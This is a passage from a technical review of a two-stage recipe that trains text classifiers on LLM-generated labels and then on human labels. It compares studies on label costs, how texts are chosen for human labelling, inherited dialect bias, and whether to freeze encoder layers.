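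### A better teacher, a bigger student

Replacing the teacher with Qwen-1.5 4B, a model eight times larger, made weak labels more effective on their own and the mixed regime less pronounced, as the illustration predicts. When weak labels are less biased, a student can improve more before it needs human labels, and training on human labels alone takes more of them to overtake it.

A stronger student needs fewer human labels to make the LLM stage unnecessary, because it learns more from each correct label. Mallen and Belrose tested this on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Their weak labels came from davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, and were 70.2% accurate. Training on 256 or even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge of the subjects, but the same numbers brought out most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the fewest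 that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, so weak labels could not help it at any labeling budget.

The GPT-4o-mini result is hard to interpret because OpenAI's service may use its own training optimisations, the model kept its original output layer while the Llama models got a new one, and its earlier training may have made exam questions unusually easy for it. The error bars are standard deviations over three runs, or seven when one stage had ten or fewer examples. Mallen and Belrose describe the whole scaling result as weak evidence.

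If the trend also holds below 8 billion parameters, the small encoders usually trained this way should keep benefiting from weak labels at higher human-label counts than Llama-3 8B did. The film-review experiment by Csanády and colleagues is consistent with this, since the smallest student gained most from the first stage.

### Choosing which texts people label

The crossover also depends on which texts people label. In a method called uncertainty sampling, the developer trains the student on the weak labels, has it classify the remaining texts, and asks people to label the ones whose predicted probability is closest to one half. Mallen and Belrose found that this raised accuracy from 77 ± 2% to 79 ± 1% at a budget of $257. It made no difference at $1,025 or above, where the student has plenty of correct labels, or at $65 or below, where the best plan includes no correct labels. Human labelling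 cannot begin until the first stage ends, which delays the project, and searching a large pool for uncertain texts takes extra computing time.

Hakimi and colleagues tested this kind of selection more thoroughly on their TikTok comments, although without a first stage on weak labels. They started with 30 labelled comments and retrained the student each time they added 50 more, up to 530. Two of their four selection rules favoured comments on which the student was uncertain, and the other two favoured comments unlike those already labelled. No rule reliably beat choosing at random. Picking uncertain comments did best, but it averaged only 0.658 over the ten rounds with human labels, against 0.647 for random choice. An LLM had already reduced the collection to comments about immigration, so a random sample was useful. Selection might help more in an unfiltered collection where relevant texts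 are rare.

### Human and LLM labels on TikTok

Mallen and Belrose's correct labels were correct by definition, but real human labels contain errors too, and these can move the crossover a long way. Hakimi and colleagues trained four encoders on human labels, on labels from GPT-5.2 and on labels from Qwen3.5. The table shows macro-F1, averaged over ten training runs, on comments whose labels were decided by majority vote among several people.

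| Training labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 human | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 GPT-5.2 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 GPT-5.2 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| 3,800 Qwen3.5 | 0.708 | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.692 |
| 24,774 Qwen3.5 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

With equal numbers of labels, training on GPT-5.2's labels worked about as well as training on human labels for three encoders and clearly better for ModernGBERT. With 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels, three encoders did 2.4 to 4.5 points better than when trained on the human labels, but the extra labels made German-bert worse. The larger GPT-5.2 set cost about a tenth as much as the human labels. Qwen3.5's labels were worse than the same number of human labels on all four encoders, and it took about 6.5 times as many to match them.

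Having 3,800 human labels did not make GPT-5.2's labels unnecessary. Macro-F1 was still rising as human labels were added, and it increased by 2 to 5 points from 530 randomly chosen human labels to 3,800.

This is probably because the human training labels were noisy. Each of the 3,800 training comments had a label from only one person, and pairs of crowd workers agreed only moderately, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.47. The test labels were majority votes, which are more reliable. Majority-vote training labels might have done better than GPT-5.2's labels, but collecting three labels per comment would have cost about $950. In the terms of the illustration, noisy annotators increase σ, so a developer needs more human labels to outweigh the same bias.

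The cybersecurity study fits this explanation. Kurniawan and colleagues removed tweets on which their annotators disagreed. Classifiers trained on human labels then beat those trained on an equal number of LLM labels by 2.9 to 3.3 F1 points. With 7.6 times as many LLM labels, the gap narrowed to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. Differences in the task and the teacher could also explain some of the contrast.

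GPT-5.2's labels had side effects. Students trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their mistakes with confidence above 0.90, compared with 11% to 30% for students trained on GPT-5.2's larger label set and 21% to 39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. A platform that sends uncertain comments to moderators would therefore catch fewer of the LLM-trained students' mistakes. All the LLMs also flagged comments about border control 45 to 63 percentage points more often than people did, although there were too few of these comments to affect the overall scores much.

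The study has no second stage, but even its LLM-only training used some human labels, because each student's score on 180 comments with majority human labels determined when its training stopped.

### Agreement among three LLMs

A developer can also improve weak labels by keeping only those on which several LLMs agree. Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, which covers the International Financial Reporting Standards, a set of accounting rules on what companies must disclose. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each labelled 20,000 pairs of a rule and a passage from a financial statement as compliant, non-compliant or unrelated. All three agreed on 11,161 pairs, and accounting analysts labelled nearly all the rest.

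Akasukpe and colleagues then trained an encoder to find the passages relevant to a rule, using pairs in which the rule applied to the passage. They compared training on 4,930 such pairs from the unanimous LLM labels with training on 1,616 from the human labels. They tested each version on 192 rules that appeared in training and 25 that did not, ranking 39,404 passages for each rule. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of rules with a relevant passage among the top 15. The two encoders had different pretraining.

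| Encoder | Labels | Familiar rules (of 192) | New rules (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSDAE | 1,616 human | 28 | 9 |
| TSDAE | 4,930 LLM | 23 | 10 |
| SimCSE | 1,616 human | 30 | 8 |
| SimCSE | 4,930 LLM | 26 | 12 |

The evidence supports the conclusion that about three unanimous LLM labels were roughly as useful for training as one human label. Akasukpe and colleagues go further and conclude that the larger number of LLM labels outweighed their errors, because the SimCSE encoder scored 48% on new rules with LLM labels and 32% with human ones. But this is a difference of four rules, and the confidence intervals overlap throughout. The human labels did better on familiar rules with both encoders, and over all 217 rules the SimCSE versions tie at 38.

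Even that ratio is uncertain, because the LLM labels came from pairs on which all three LLMs agreed, which are probably easier, while the human labels came from pairs on which they disagreed. The human labels are also imperfect. The three analysts agreed only modestly on a sample of the disputed pairs (Fleiss' kappa 0.39), and one analyst alone labelled most of the remaining disputed pairs.

Another experiment in the same study comes closer to showing when weak labels stop helping. Akasukpe and colleagues trained a classifier on about 7,000 human labels to decide the disputed pairs, with the three LLMs' own probabilities as inputs. Adding the 11,161 unanimous LLM labels to the training set did not measurably improve the results, with a weighted F1 of 0.810 against 0.808 to 0.817 without them. However, this was a hard test for the weak labels because it included only pairs on which the LLMs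 had disagreed.

### Cheaper labels and better teachers

LLM prices are falling quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in that family, by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). A token is a word or part of a word. Akasukpe and colleagues used about 344 input and 25 output tokens per pair, which cost $0.89 per thousand pairs with GPT-4.1. At Luna's new prices, a thousand pairs would cost about 10 cents, not counting any tokens the model uses for reasoning. One human label in the TikTok study cost 8.3 cents, which would cover about 800 pairs with Luna.

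This is part of a longer trend of falling prices. Du (2026) estimated in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the price of economy models halves about every 1.1 years. Phillips (2026) reports in *The AI boom has a new complication* that one index of the price paid per token fell by 54% between late May and October 2026, partly because customers were switching to cheaper models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the price of a fixed level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

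Cheaper weak labels help almost only developers with very small budgets. Mallen and Belrose reported results with weak labels priced at 10 cents and at 1 cent, and the effect is clear in one version of their method, which rewards the student for confident predictions during the first stage.

| Budget | Accuracy, weak labels at 10 cents | Accuracy, weak labels at 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 59% | 69% |
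| $65 | 69% | 75% |
| $257 | 76% | 76% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 86% | 86% |

At budgets of $257 or more, cutting the price of weak labels tenfold made no difference, and at $4,097 the best split still contained no weak labels. By then the student had already learned what it could from them.

A lower price matters more when the developer spends the saving on a better teacher. *When is a better LLM worth paying for?* (2026) treats each source of labels, whether a cheap LLM, a stronger one, a person or a combination, as having its own cost, bias and variance. In the illustration, the weak labels are worth σ²/b² human labels, so halving the bias b from 0.1 to 0.05 raises their worth from 100 to 400.

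Learning curves show the same sensitivity. *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (2026) compared LLMs used without training with conventional models trained on tables of data, and modeled a trained model's error with N labels as aN^(−k) + c, where c is the error that remains however many labels it has. If the LLM has error e, the trained model overtakes it once N exceeds (a/(e − c))^(1/k). With the invented values a = 2, k = ½ and c = 0.10, the trained model needs more than 1,600 labels to beat an LLM with a 15% error rate and more than 10,000 to beat one with a 12% error rate. If the LLM's error is 10% or lower, no number of labels is enough.

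On these tables, the trained model overtook the LLM with the labels already available in 86% of dataset-model combinations. Text is likely to be harder for a small trained model, and the recipe's student, unlike an LLM used directly, improves with more labels. But a developer can make the same kind of estimate by training the student with and without the first stage on 50, 100, 200 and 400 of the human labels and seeing how quickly the performance gap closes.

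Better teachers should therefore raise the crossover, but a more capable LLM may still disagree with the annotators, as every LLM did about border control. The choice of teacher also matters less as human labels accumulate. When Shubeli and colleagues compared two sources of weak labels for hate speech, the gap in AUC fell from 0.058 with 200 human labels to 0.013 with 2,000.

The crossover point is less clear for tasks that demand very high accuracy. Mallen and Belrose did not study classifiers that must be right more than 99% of the time, because their benchmarks contain too many errors to measure accuracy that high. They suggest that human labels could matter more for such tasks because people would have to settle the edge cases, but could matter less if the classifier already represents the task clearly.

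## Which of the LLM's errors survive the second stage?

Human labels correct the classifier only where they differ from what it has already learned. An LLM error is therefore likely to survive if it affects kinds of text that are rare in the human-labelled set, or if people mislabel the same texts in the same way. Subtle errors about small groups of people can meet both conditions, and they usually don't show up in an overall score.

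### How an error passes from one stage to the next

Take the earlier invented example, in which an LLM mistakes posts about foreign countries, 3% of a collection, for posts about immigration, and the student learns to give them a 0.91 probability of being about immigration. Suppose the student is a linear classifier, which has a weight for each feature of a text, adds up the weights of the features present and turns the total into a probability. One feature is whether the post mentions a foreign country. In the second stage, each human-labelled post changes that feature's weight by an amount proportional to

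(p − y) · x

where p is the student's probability, y is the human label (1 for immigration, 0 otherwise), and x is 1 if the post mentions a foreign country and 0 if it does not. When x is 0 the weight does not move, so people can label any number of posts about tax or football without weakening the mistaken rule. When someone labels a post about a holiday in Portugal, y is 0 and the post pulls the weight down with a strength of 0.91. When someone labels a post about immigration from Portugal, y is 1 and the post pulls the weight up with a strength of only 0.09. A label that contradicts the rule therefore has ten times the effect of one that agrees with it.

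Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) argue in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* that, for any linear classifier, each update to the weights is a multiple of one training example's features. The second stage therefore cannot change the weights in directions perpendicular to the features of all its examples. With 200 human-labelled texts and 768 features, as many as BERT's head receives, the weights stay exactly as the first stage left them in at least 568 independent directions.

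Whether the human labels cover a group of posts depends partly on luck. A random sample of 100 posts typically includes about three on foreign countries, but roughly 5% of such samples include none. If a group makes up 0.5% of the collection, about 37% of random samples of 200 posts miss it.

BERT does not separate kinds of text this neatly. Posts on different subjects share most of the parameters, so a correction to one kind of post can spread to others. Salman and colleagues tested whether a learned bias survives further training in image classifiers. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, trained a classifier on it, and then trained that classifier further on other collections without any squares. Adding a square to a test image still made the final classifier more likely to get it wrong. The effect was weaker when they retrained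 the whole network than when they retrained only the last layer, but it did not disappear. Its strength did not depend on how many of the first-stage images had squares, and it appeared even when few did. A rare error in the weak labels may therefore survive the second stage too.

The same thing happened with more natural associations. In one test, the first-stage photographs of dogs always included people and those of cats never did. Salman and colleagues then trained the classifier on photographs of dogs and cats without people, but it was still highly sensitive to whether a person was in the picture. However, when yellow squares were spread evenly across all the classes in the second-stage images, retraining the whole network did remove the planted association. The second stage therefore needs examples that contradict the error, because leaving the error out is not enough.

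The number of second-stage examples needed to remove a bias learned in the first stage varies widely. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) first trained an image classifier to tell men from women, then trained it to recognise features of a face such as earrings. They measured bias as the difference in false positives between women and men, and compared the result with classifiers whose first task was not directly about gender. After 1,024 second-stage images, the first task had increased the bias for four of the eleven features and made no difference for the other seven. The extra bias disappeared after about 512 images for earrings, but took about 4,096 for bags under the eyes, which are harder to see and more strongly associated with gender in the data.

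Wang and Russakovsky reduced inherited bias more efficiently by changing which images they used than by adding more. In one case, raising the strength of the gender association in the second-stage set from 20% to 30% cut the inherited bias almost in half without lowering performance. A developer who knows that an LLM misreads posts about foreign countries can likewise put more of those posts in the human-labelled set, but this doesn't help with errors the developer hasn't noticed.

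Text classifiers also keep part of what they learn first. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied classifiers that wrongly flag harmless sentences because they contain words such as "muslim". They split human-labelled posts from the social network Gab into halves and trained two versions of RoBERTa on one half and then the other. In the first stage, one version had a penalty that discouraged it from relying on the names of groups. The second stage was the same for both versions and had no penalty.

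Jin and colleagues then measured how far the false-positive rate for each group's name differed from the overall rate, and added up the differences. The total was 17.7 after an ordinary first stage and 10.0 after a first stage with the penalty, so the first stage still had a visible effect after a second stage with just as many examples, all labelled by people. When the second-stage data came from a different website, the totals were 8.3 and 6.9, a difference within the variation between runs.

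Similar overall scores can hide differences that survive the second stage. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued RoBERTa's self-supervised pretraining on left-leaning or right-leaning news and Reddit posts, then trained every version on the same hate-speech labels, using two training sets, one of which had 76,736 posts. The versions had similar overall scores but differed significantly in how well they detected hate against particular groups.

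*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) reports a more optimistic result. In two classification tasks, including guessing people's occupations from online biographies, bias in the second-stage data explained most of the variation in the final classifier's bias. But altering the associations in that data changed the classifier's behaviour only occasionally, and only when the model had no pretraining. This second finding is more consistent with the other results than the title's claim is.

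### Hate speech from one dataset to another

*Self-Train, Then Buy* is the most detailed experiment on how human labels correct an LLM's labels. Shubeli and colleagues trained BERT as a hate-speech classifier on the human labels of one English dataset, then adapted it to another. They used three datasets, which gives six possible transfers. The datasets are Davidson (tweets), HatEval (tweets about women and immigrants) and HateXplain (posts from Twitter and Gab).

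For each transfer, Llama-3-8B labelled between 2,671 and 5,000 posts from the new dataset, and BERT trained on the labels Llama was confident in. Shubeli and colleagues then revealed up to 2,000 of the dataset's own human labels, 200 at a time, to simulate buying them. BERT's AUC, averaged over the six transfers, was 0.672 before training on anything from the new dataset and 0.861 after training on Llama's labels. Llama's AUC was 0.874.

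| Human labels, chosen at random | AUC with Llama's labels | AUC without Llama's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.865 | 0.765 |
| 1,000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| 2,000 | 0.899 | 0.891 |

Training on Llama's labels before human labels increased the AUC by 0.100 with 200 human labels and by 0.008 with 2,000. The human labels were slow to correct the errors the classifier had learned from Llama. The first 200 raised the AUC from 0.861 to only 0.865, and 2,000 raised it to 0.899.

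Part of the reason is the pooled retraining described earlier, which kept all of Llama's labels in the training set except those that people had replaced. Because of this pooling, the experiment also does not isolate the effect of training on one kind of label before the other. With 200 random purchases, people had checked only 4% of the posts available from HatEval, so they could have fixed only about 4% of Llama's errors there. With 2,000, they had checked 40%. The two-stage recipe removes all the weak labels from the training set after the first stage, so the errors survive only in the student's parameters.

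Llama's accuracy varied greatly between datasets. The table shows how many of its confident labels differed from the human labels, and the average AUC of the two transfers into each dataset.

| New dataset | Llama's confident labels that were wrong | AUC of Llama | AUC of BERT with Llama's labels | AUC of BERT with 2,000 random human labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 7.3% | 0.945 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
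| HatEval | 24.2% | 0.799 | 0.769 | 0.839 |
| HateXplain | 35.2% | 0.877 | 0.847 | 0.889 |

Llama made the most mistakes on HateXplain, but the student still ranked HateXplain's posts better than HatEval's, probably because 99% of Llama's errors on HateXplain were harmless posts that it labelled hateful. Like the class-dependent errors described earlier, errors in a single direction can leave the ranking largely intact. Under several of the ten phrasings of the question, offensive language counted as hate speech, while Shubeli and colleagues counted a HateXplain post as hateful only if most annotators had called it hate speech.

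The effect on actual decisions could be severe. If 40.6% of the confidently labelled posts were hateful, as in the test set, Llama wrongly flagged about 59% of the harmless ones. The AUC scores do not show whether the human labels corrected this error, although even a small random sample should reveal it.

Llama ranked the posts in HatEval less well, so its errors there probably depended more on the content of the posts. Human labels also helped most on HatEval, adding about 0.07 to the AUC, compared with 0.04 on HateXplain and almost nothing on Davidson. Across all the transfers, 19.1% of the randomly chosen human labels replaced a wrong label in the training set. The others either matched Llama's label or covered a post that had been left out of the training set because Llama was too unsure about it.

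Shubeli and colleagues repeated the experiment with two open models from the OLMo family. The 7-billion-parameter version did about as well as Llama. The 1-billion-parameter version was a poor labeller, with an AUC of 0.654, and 41% of its confident labels were wrong, compared with 22% of Llama's. Adding the weak model's labels still raised the student's AUC by 0.032 when there were 200 random human labels. With 2,000 human labels, adding them lowered the AUC by 0.003, so they no longer helped but did little harm.

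The weak model did far more harm on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements rated by people. Its AUC there was 0.357, worse than guessing, because it tended to score harmless statements above hateful ones. BERT learned this reversed ranking. Even after 2,000 human labels, the best combined training for each starting dataset averaged an AUC of only 0.550, compared with 0.800 for human labels alone. The weak model was confident about 61% of the 8,012 statements, so when statements were chosen at random for human labelling, its labels still outnumbered the human ones by almost two to one. Training on the human labels last would probably have done better. As Shubeli and colleagues note, a small labelled sample would have revealed the weak model's poor performance before any training.

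The students trained on Llama's labels never matched Llama on ToxiGen. Llama had an AUC of 0.915, and the best students averaged 0.862 with 2,000 human labels. Training on Llama's labels first still raised the AUC by 0.055 over random human labels alone.

The human labels may have lowered the students' scores on the official HatEval test set. In the main experiment, Shubeli and colleagues took both the training and test posts from HatEval's released training data, and the best students for the two transfers scored 0.871 and 0.865 with 2,000 human labels. On the official test set, students trained in the same way scored 0.657 and 0.683, while Llama scored 0.763. Tweets with certain hashtags or words are labeled hateful at different rates in HatEval's official training and test sets. The students probably learned from the human labels to associate these words with hate, and this association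 no longer held in the test set. Llama was not trained on those labels, so it could not have learned the association from them.

### Choosing which posts people label

If human labels work by contradicting the LLM, it seems sensible to have people label the posts where the LLM is most likely to be wrong. Shubeli and colleagues compared random choice with three ways of doing this. Student uncertainty is the uncertainty sampling described earlier, and teacher uncertainty applies the same rule to Llama's probabilities. Disagreement picks the posts on which BERT's probability p and Llama's probability q differ most, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

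JSD = ½ [KL(p ‖ m) + KL(q ‖ m)], where m = (p + q)/2

This measure is larger when the two models disagree confidently. If BERT gives a post a probability of 0.9 and Llama gives it 0.1, the divergence is 0.37. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.02. The table shows the mean AUC over the six transfers. For each transfer, the disagreement row uses the better of this measure and a similar one, which gives disagreement a slight advantage.

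| How posts were chosen | 200 human labels | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, without Llama's labels | 0.765 | 0.852 | 0.891 |
| Random | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| Student uncertainty | 0.866 | 0.888 | 0.902 |
| Teacher uncertainty | 0.869 | 0.891 | 0.905 |
| Disagreement | 0.863 | 0.883 | 0.906 |

Picking posts by disagreement found more of Llama's errors than picking them at random. Llama had mislabelled 39.7% of the posts picked by disagreement, compared with 25.5% of the random ones. Human labels replaced a wrong label in the training set for 27.3% of the posts picked by disagreement and 19.1% of the random ones. At those rates, 200 human labels would correct about 55 errors instead of 38, and 17 extra corrections matter little when thousands of weak labels remain. Llama's labels mattered much more than the choice of posts because they covered most of the collection and taught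 BERT what hate speech looks like in the new dataset.

How posts were chosen for human labeling mattered more in individual datasets. With 2,000 human labels, choosing by disagreement beat random choice by about 0.03 on both transfers to HatEval but was 0.018 worse on one of the transfers to HateXplain. Choosing by teacher uncertainty worked best on HateXplain, where the student needed 800 human labels to beat the best method without them, compared with 1,200 or 1,600 with random choice. With student uncertainty, 2,000 labels were not enough. The posts Llama was unsure about had no weak labels, so human labels for them filled gaps in the training set.

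The two uncertainty rules, like the entropy ranking that Lu and Smith tried, miss errors that the LLM makes confidently. Choosing by disagreement can miss them too. In the foreign-country example, the student has learned to be as sure as the teacher that the holiday post is about immigration. Random choice at least finds such posts in proportion to how common they are.

A rule can also learn from the errors that people have already found. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a method that trains a small model to predict when the LLM is wrong from the LLM's label and stated confidence. The small model would quickly detect that an LLM wrongly flags harmless posts with high confidence. But it cannot tell a holiday post from a post that is really about immigration if the LLM gives both the same label and confidence, because those are its only inputs.

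Hakimi and colleagues repeated their selection experiment with an LLM instead of people labelling the TikTok comments, and again no selection rule reliably beat random choice. Labelling a random sample also lets a developer estimate how often the teacher is wrong, whereas labelling examples chosen for their difficulty exaggerates the error rate.

### Errors about particular groups of people

A developer who has only a few human labels might use them only to set the student's threshold. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested when that is enough in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*. They trained an image classifier to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms from three manufacturers' machines. For one manufacturer at a time, they changed the label to "not dense" for 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories. They then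 set the threshold so that the classifier flagged 10% of the non-dense validation images, using either the correct validation labels or labels with the same errors.

The table shows the share of truly dense images that the classifier recognised in the group with the wrong labels. For comparison, Stanley and colleagues also put the errors in a random third of the images, which the classifier could not tell apart from the rest.

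| Group with wrong labels | Share of all images | No label errors | Errors, correct labels for threshold | Errors, wrong labels for threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| Random third | 33.3% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |

Correct validation labels repaired almost all the damage when the errors affected most of the images or a random third of them. They helped little when the errors were in either of the two small groups of machines, because the classifier had learned a separate mistake for those machines, while images from the other machines largely determined the threshold. When the errors were in the Fujifilm images, the classifier missed 25% of their dense cases instead of 8%, while its results for the other two manufacturers hardly changed. Fujifilm images were so rare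 that the extra misses would barely have affected an overall score.

Stanley and colleagues simulated only one kind of error and did not retrain the classifier on correct labels. For text, the nearest equivalent of the Fujifilm images might be posts in a minority dialect, which a student model can easily recognise by their wording.

LLMs judge posts in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) differently from posts in Standard American English. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 LLMs from nine organisations pairs of texts with the same content, one in each dialect. Eighteen labelled the AAVE texts toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9.1 percentage points. All 19 labelled the AAVE texts angry more often, by 15.3 points on average. Törnberg wrote only 20 pairs, so the size of the gap could differ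 in real posts, but the direction was the same in almost every model. Switching to another LLM is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

Törnberg warns that checking the LLM against a small human-labelled sample is unlikely to reveal such a gap, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose 5% of posts are in the dialect and a developer has people label 200 random posts. About ten will be in the dialect, and a gap of nine percentage points would produce about one extra error among them. The developer would not notice it, and one human label contradicting the LLM's would hardly change the student in the second stage.

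Large and common errors are much easier to correct. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) compared three open LLMs with human labels on tweets about abortion. People labelled 67.5% of the tweets as opposing abortion, but Mistral labelled only 43.9% that way and labelled many of the tweets it missed as neutral. In a sample of 200 human-labelled tweets with the same proportions, at least 47 would have a different label from Mistral's, which gives the second stage plenty of examples to learn from. On a separate task, Mistral labelled 75.2% of tweets as hate speech, while people labelled 43.0% that way. A small human sample would reveal that error as well.

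Training on human labels does not always remove an LLM's errors, even when the labels contradict them. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) examined how an article's tone towards a political topic relates to the ideology that readers see in it. LLMs without task-specific training exaggerated this link compared with human annotators. Fine-tuning on human labels brought their estimates closer to the human ones, but a difference remained. These LLMs were trained directly on human labels, so their biases came from pretraining and not from a teacher's labels.

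A newer LLM may still have such biases. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 saved versions of LLMs from different points in training. Social biases appeared very early in pretraining, and their overall level then stayed stable. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) similarly found that models with the same pretraining had more similar cognitive biases than models with the same instruction training.

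Developers may also have corrected only the biases that are easy to see. All 19 LLMs that Törnberg tested rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, which reverses the discrimination that studies of human employers have found. But they all rated writers of African American Vernacular English as less hireable, by 30.5 percentage points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers concentrated their corrections on names because auditors can easily test for bias by swapping names but rarely test for dialect. A second stage on human labels could have the same weakness if the people who choose the texts overlook some groups.

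Human labels can also contain the bias. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on moderation, describes a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues examined widely used hate-speech datasets. Classifiers trained on the datasets' human labels were up to twice as likely to call tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became significantly less likely to label it offensive. If an LLM and the annotators share this bias, the second stage will reinforce it, however many human labels the developer buys.

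This makes the high scores on the Davidson dataset harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues chose that dataset for their experiments because of its known bias against African American English. Shubeli's students ranked its posts with an AUC of 0.97, but a student could score that well by copying the annotators' bias along with their other judgments. Shubeli and colleagues recommend testing a classifier by subgroup and dialect before use, though their own scores are for whole datasets. Such a test needs human labels for each group, and the annotators need instructions that mention dialect, or the test will count biased predictions as correct.

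## Should part of the classifier be frozen in the second stage?

In the second stage, a developer can retrain the whole student or freeze part of it, leaving those parameters as the first stage set them. Freezing stops a small human-labelled set from undoing what the student learned from thousands of weak labels, but it also preserves the LLM's errors. No published study appears to have compared freezing strategies for training on LLM labels and then human labels, so developers have to infer an answer from related settings. Results there mostly favour training the whole student at a low learning rate, starting from the head trained in the first stage. Training only the head makes most sense when there are a few dozen human labels.

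### What each option can change

Smit and colleagues report that CheXbert's encoder has about 110 million parameters and its 14 heads, one per observation, have about 40,000 in total. Training only the heads therefore adjusts about one parameter in 2,750. The table gives rough counts for an encoder of that size with common settings.

| What the second stage trains | Parameters it can adjust | What it can change |
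|---|---|---|
| Everything | 110 million | How the student represents texts and how it decides |
| Head only | 40,000 | How the head weighs the encoder's outputs |
| Head first, then everything | 40,000, then 110 million | Everything, but the encoder moves only after the head fits |
| One more layer at a time, from the head down | Rises to 110 million | Everything, with the lowest layers changing least |
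| LoRA | 300,000 plus the head | A limited correction to the encoder's matrices |
| Adapters | 1 to 2 million plus the head | Small extra steps between the encoder's layers |
| BitFit | 100,000 plus the head | The offsets the encoder adds after each multiplication |

LoRA adjusts a large encoder by training a small number of parameters. BERT's layers contain matrices W of 768 by 768 numbers. LoRA keeps W frozen and adds a product AB, where A is 768 by 8 and B is 8 by 768, so the layer uses W + AB. The 12,288 trainable numbers adjust a matrix of 589,824, but only by amounts that can be written as a product of this shape. An adapter instead reduces a layer's 768 outputs to, for example, 48 numbers and then expands them back to 768.

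### Errors in the head and errors in the encoder

Suppose the LLM mistakes posts about foreign countries for posts about immigration, and the encoder produces two features: m, which is 1 if a post discusses immigration, and c, which is 1 if it mentions a foreign country. After the first stage, the head computes 6m + 6c − 3 and flags a post when the total is above zero. A post about a holiday in Portugal scores 3, so the student flags it. Training only the head on a few human labels for such posts can correct this by lowering the weight on c to 0. The holiday post then scores −3, and a post about asylum rules scores 3.

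But the LLM gave both kinds of post the same label, so the first stage did little to keep m and c separate. Suppose it merged them into a single feature that is 1 if either m or c is 1. The head then receives the same input for the holiday post and the asylum post, so it gives them the same score whatever its weights. If 10% of posts are about immigration and another 3% only mention a foreign country, 77% of the posts with this feature are about immigration, and the best possible head flags them all, including the holiday posts. The classifier can learn to distinguish the two kinds of post only if the second stage also trains the encoder.

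A real encoder would more likely shrink the difference between the two posts than erase it. If they differ by only 0.01 in some feature, a head could still separate them with a weight of several hundred, but a short training run would not reach a weight that large.

Encoders seem to retain more useful information than their classifiers' mistakes suggest. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained classifiers on data with a misleading clue, such as a word that usually appears with one class. They then replaced the head with one fitted on a small set in which the clue no longer predicted the class. For a BERT classifier that sorted online comments into toxic and neutral, accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, defined by the comment's label and the identity it mentions, rose from 55.6% to 70.1%. On pairs of sentences,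 where words like "never" misleadingly suggested a contradiction, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7%.

The repair lowered average accuracy on the toxic comments from 92.1% to 87.2%, and Kirichenko and colleagues needed to know which group each example belonged to in order to balance the small set. The method also failed in one extreme test, on images with a simple digit above a photograph of a car or truck. A new head could not recover the vehicle from the encoder's output when the digit predicted the vehicle in every training image, but it could when 1% of the training images broke the pattern.

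Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data. It could improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, but the classifier still relied on spurious correlations.

LLM errors are probably harder to repair this way. In these experiments the training labels were correct, so training pushed the encoder to represent the real distinction wherever the clue failed. If an LLM flags 90% of harmless posts about foreign countries, most of the labels that could teach the distinction are wrong. In image experiments by Salman and colleagues, retraining the whole network also weakened an inherited bias more than retraining only the last layer did.

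### Freezing an encoder that has not learned the task

Smit and colleagues tested two classifiers with frozen encoders on X-ray reports, and both did much worse than one trained in full. Training all of BERT on the radiologists' labels gave an F1 of 0.705. Training only the heads gave 0.286 when they used BERT's output for a marker at the start of the report, and 0.396 when they used the average output over all the words.

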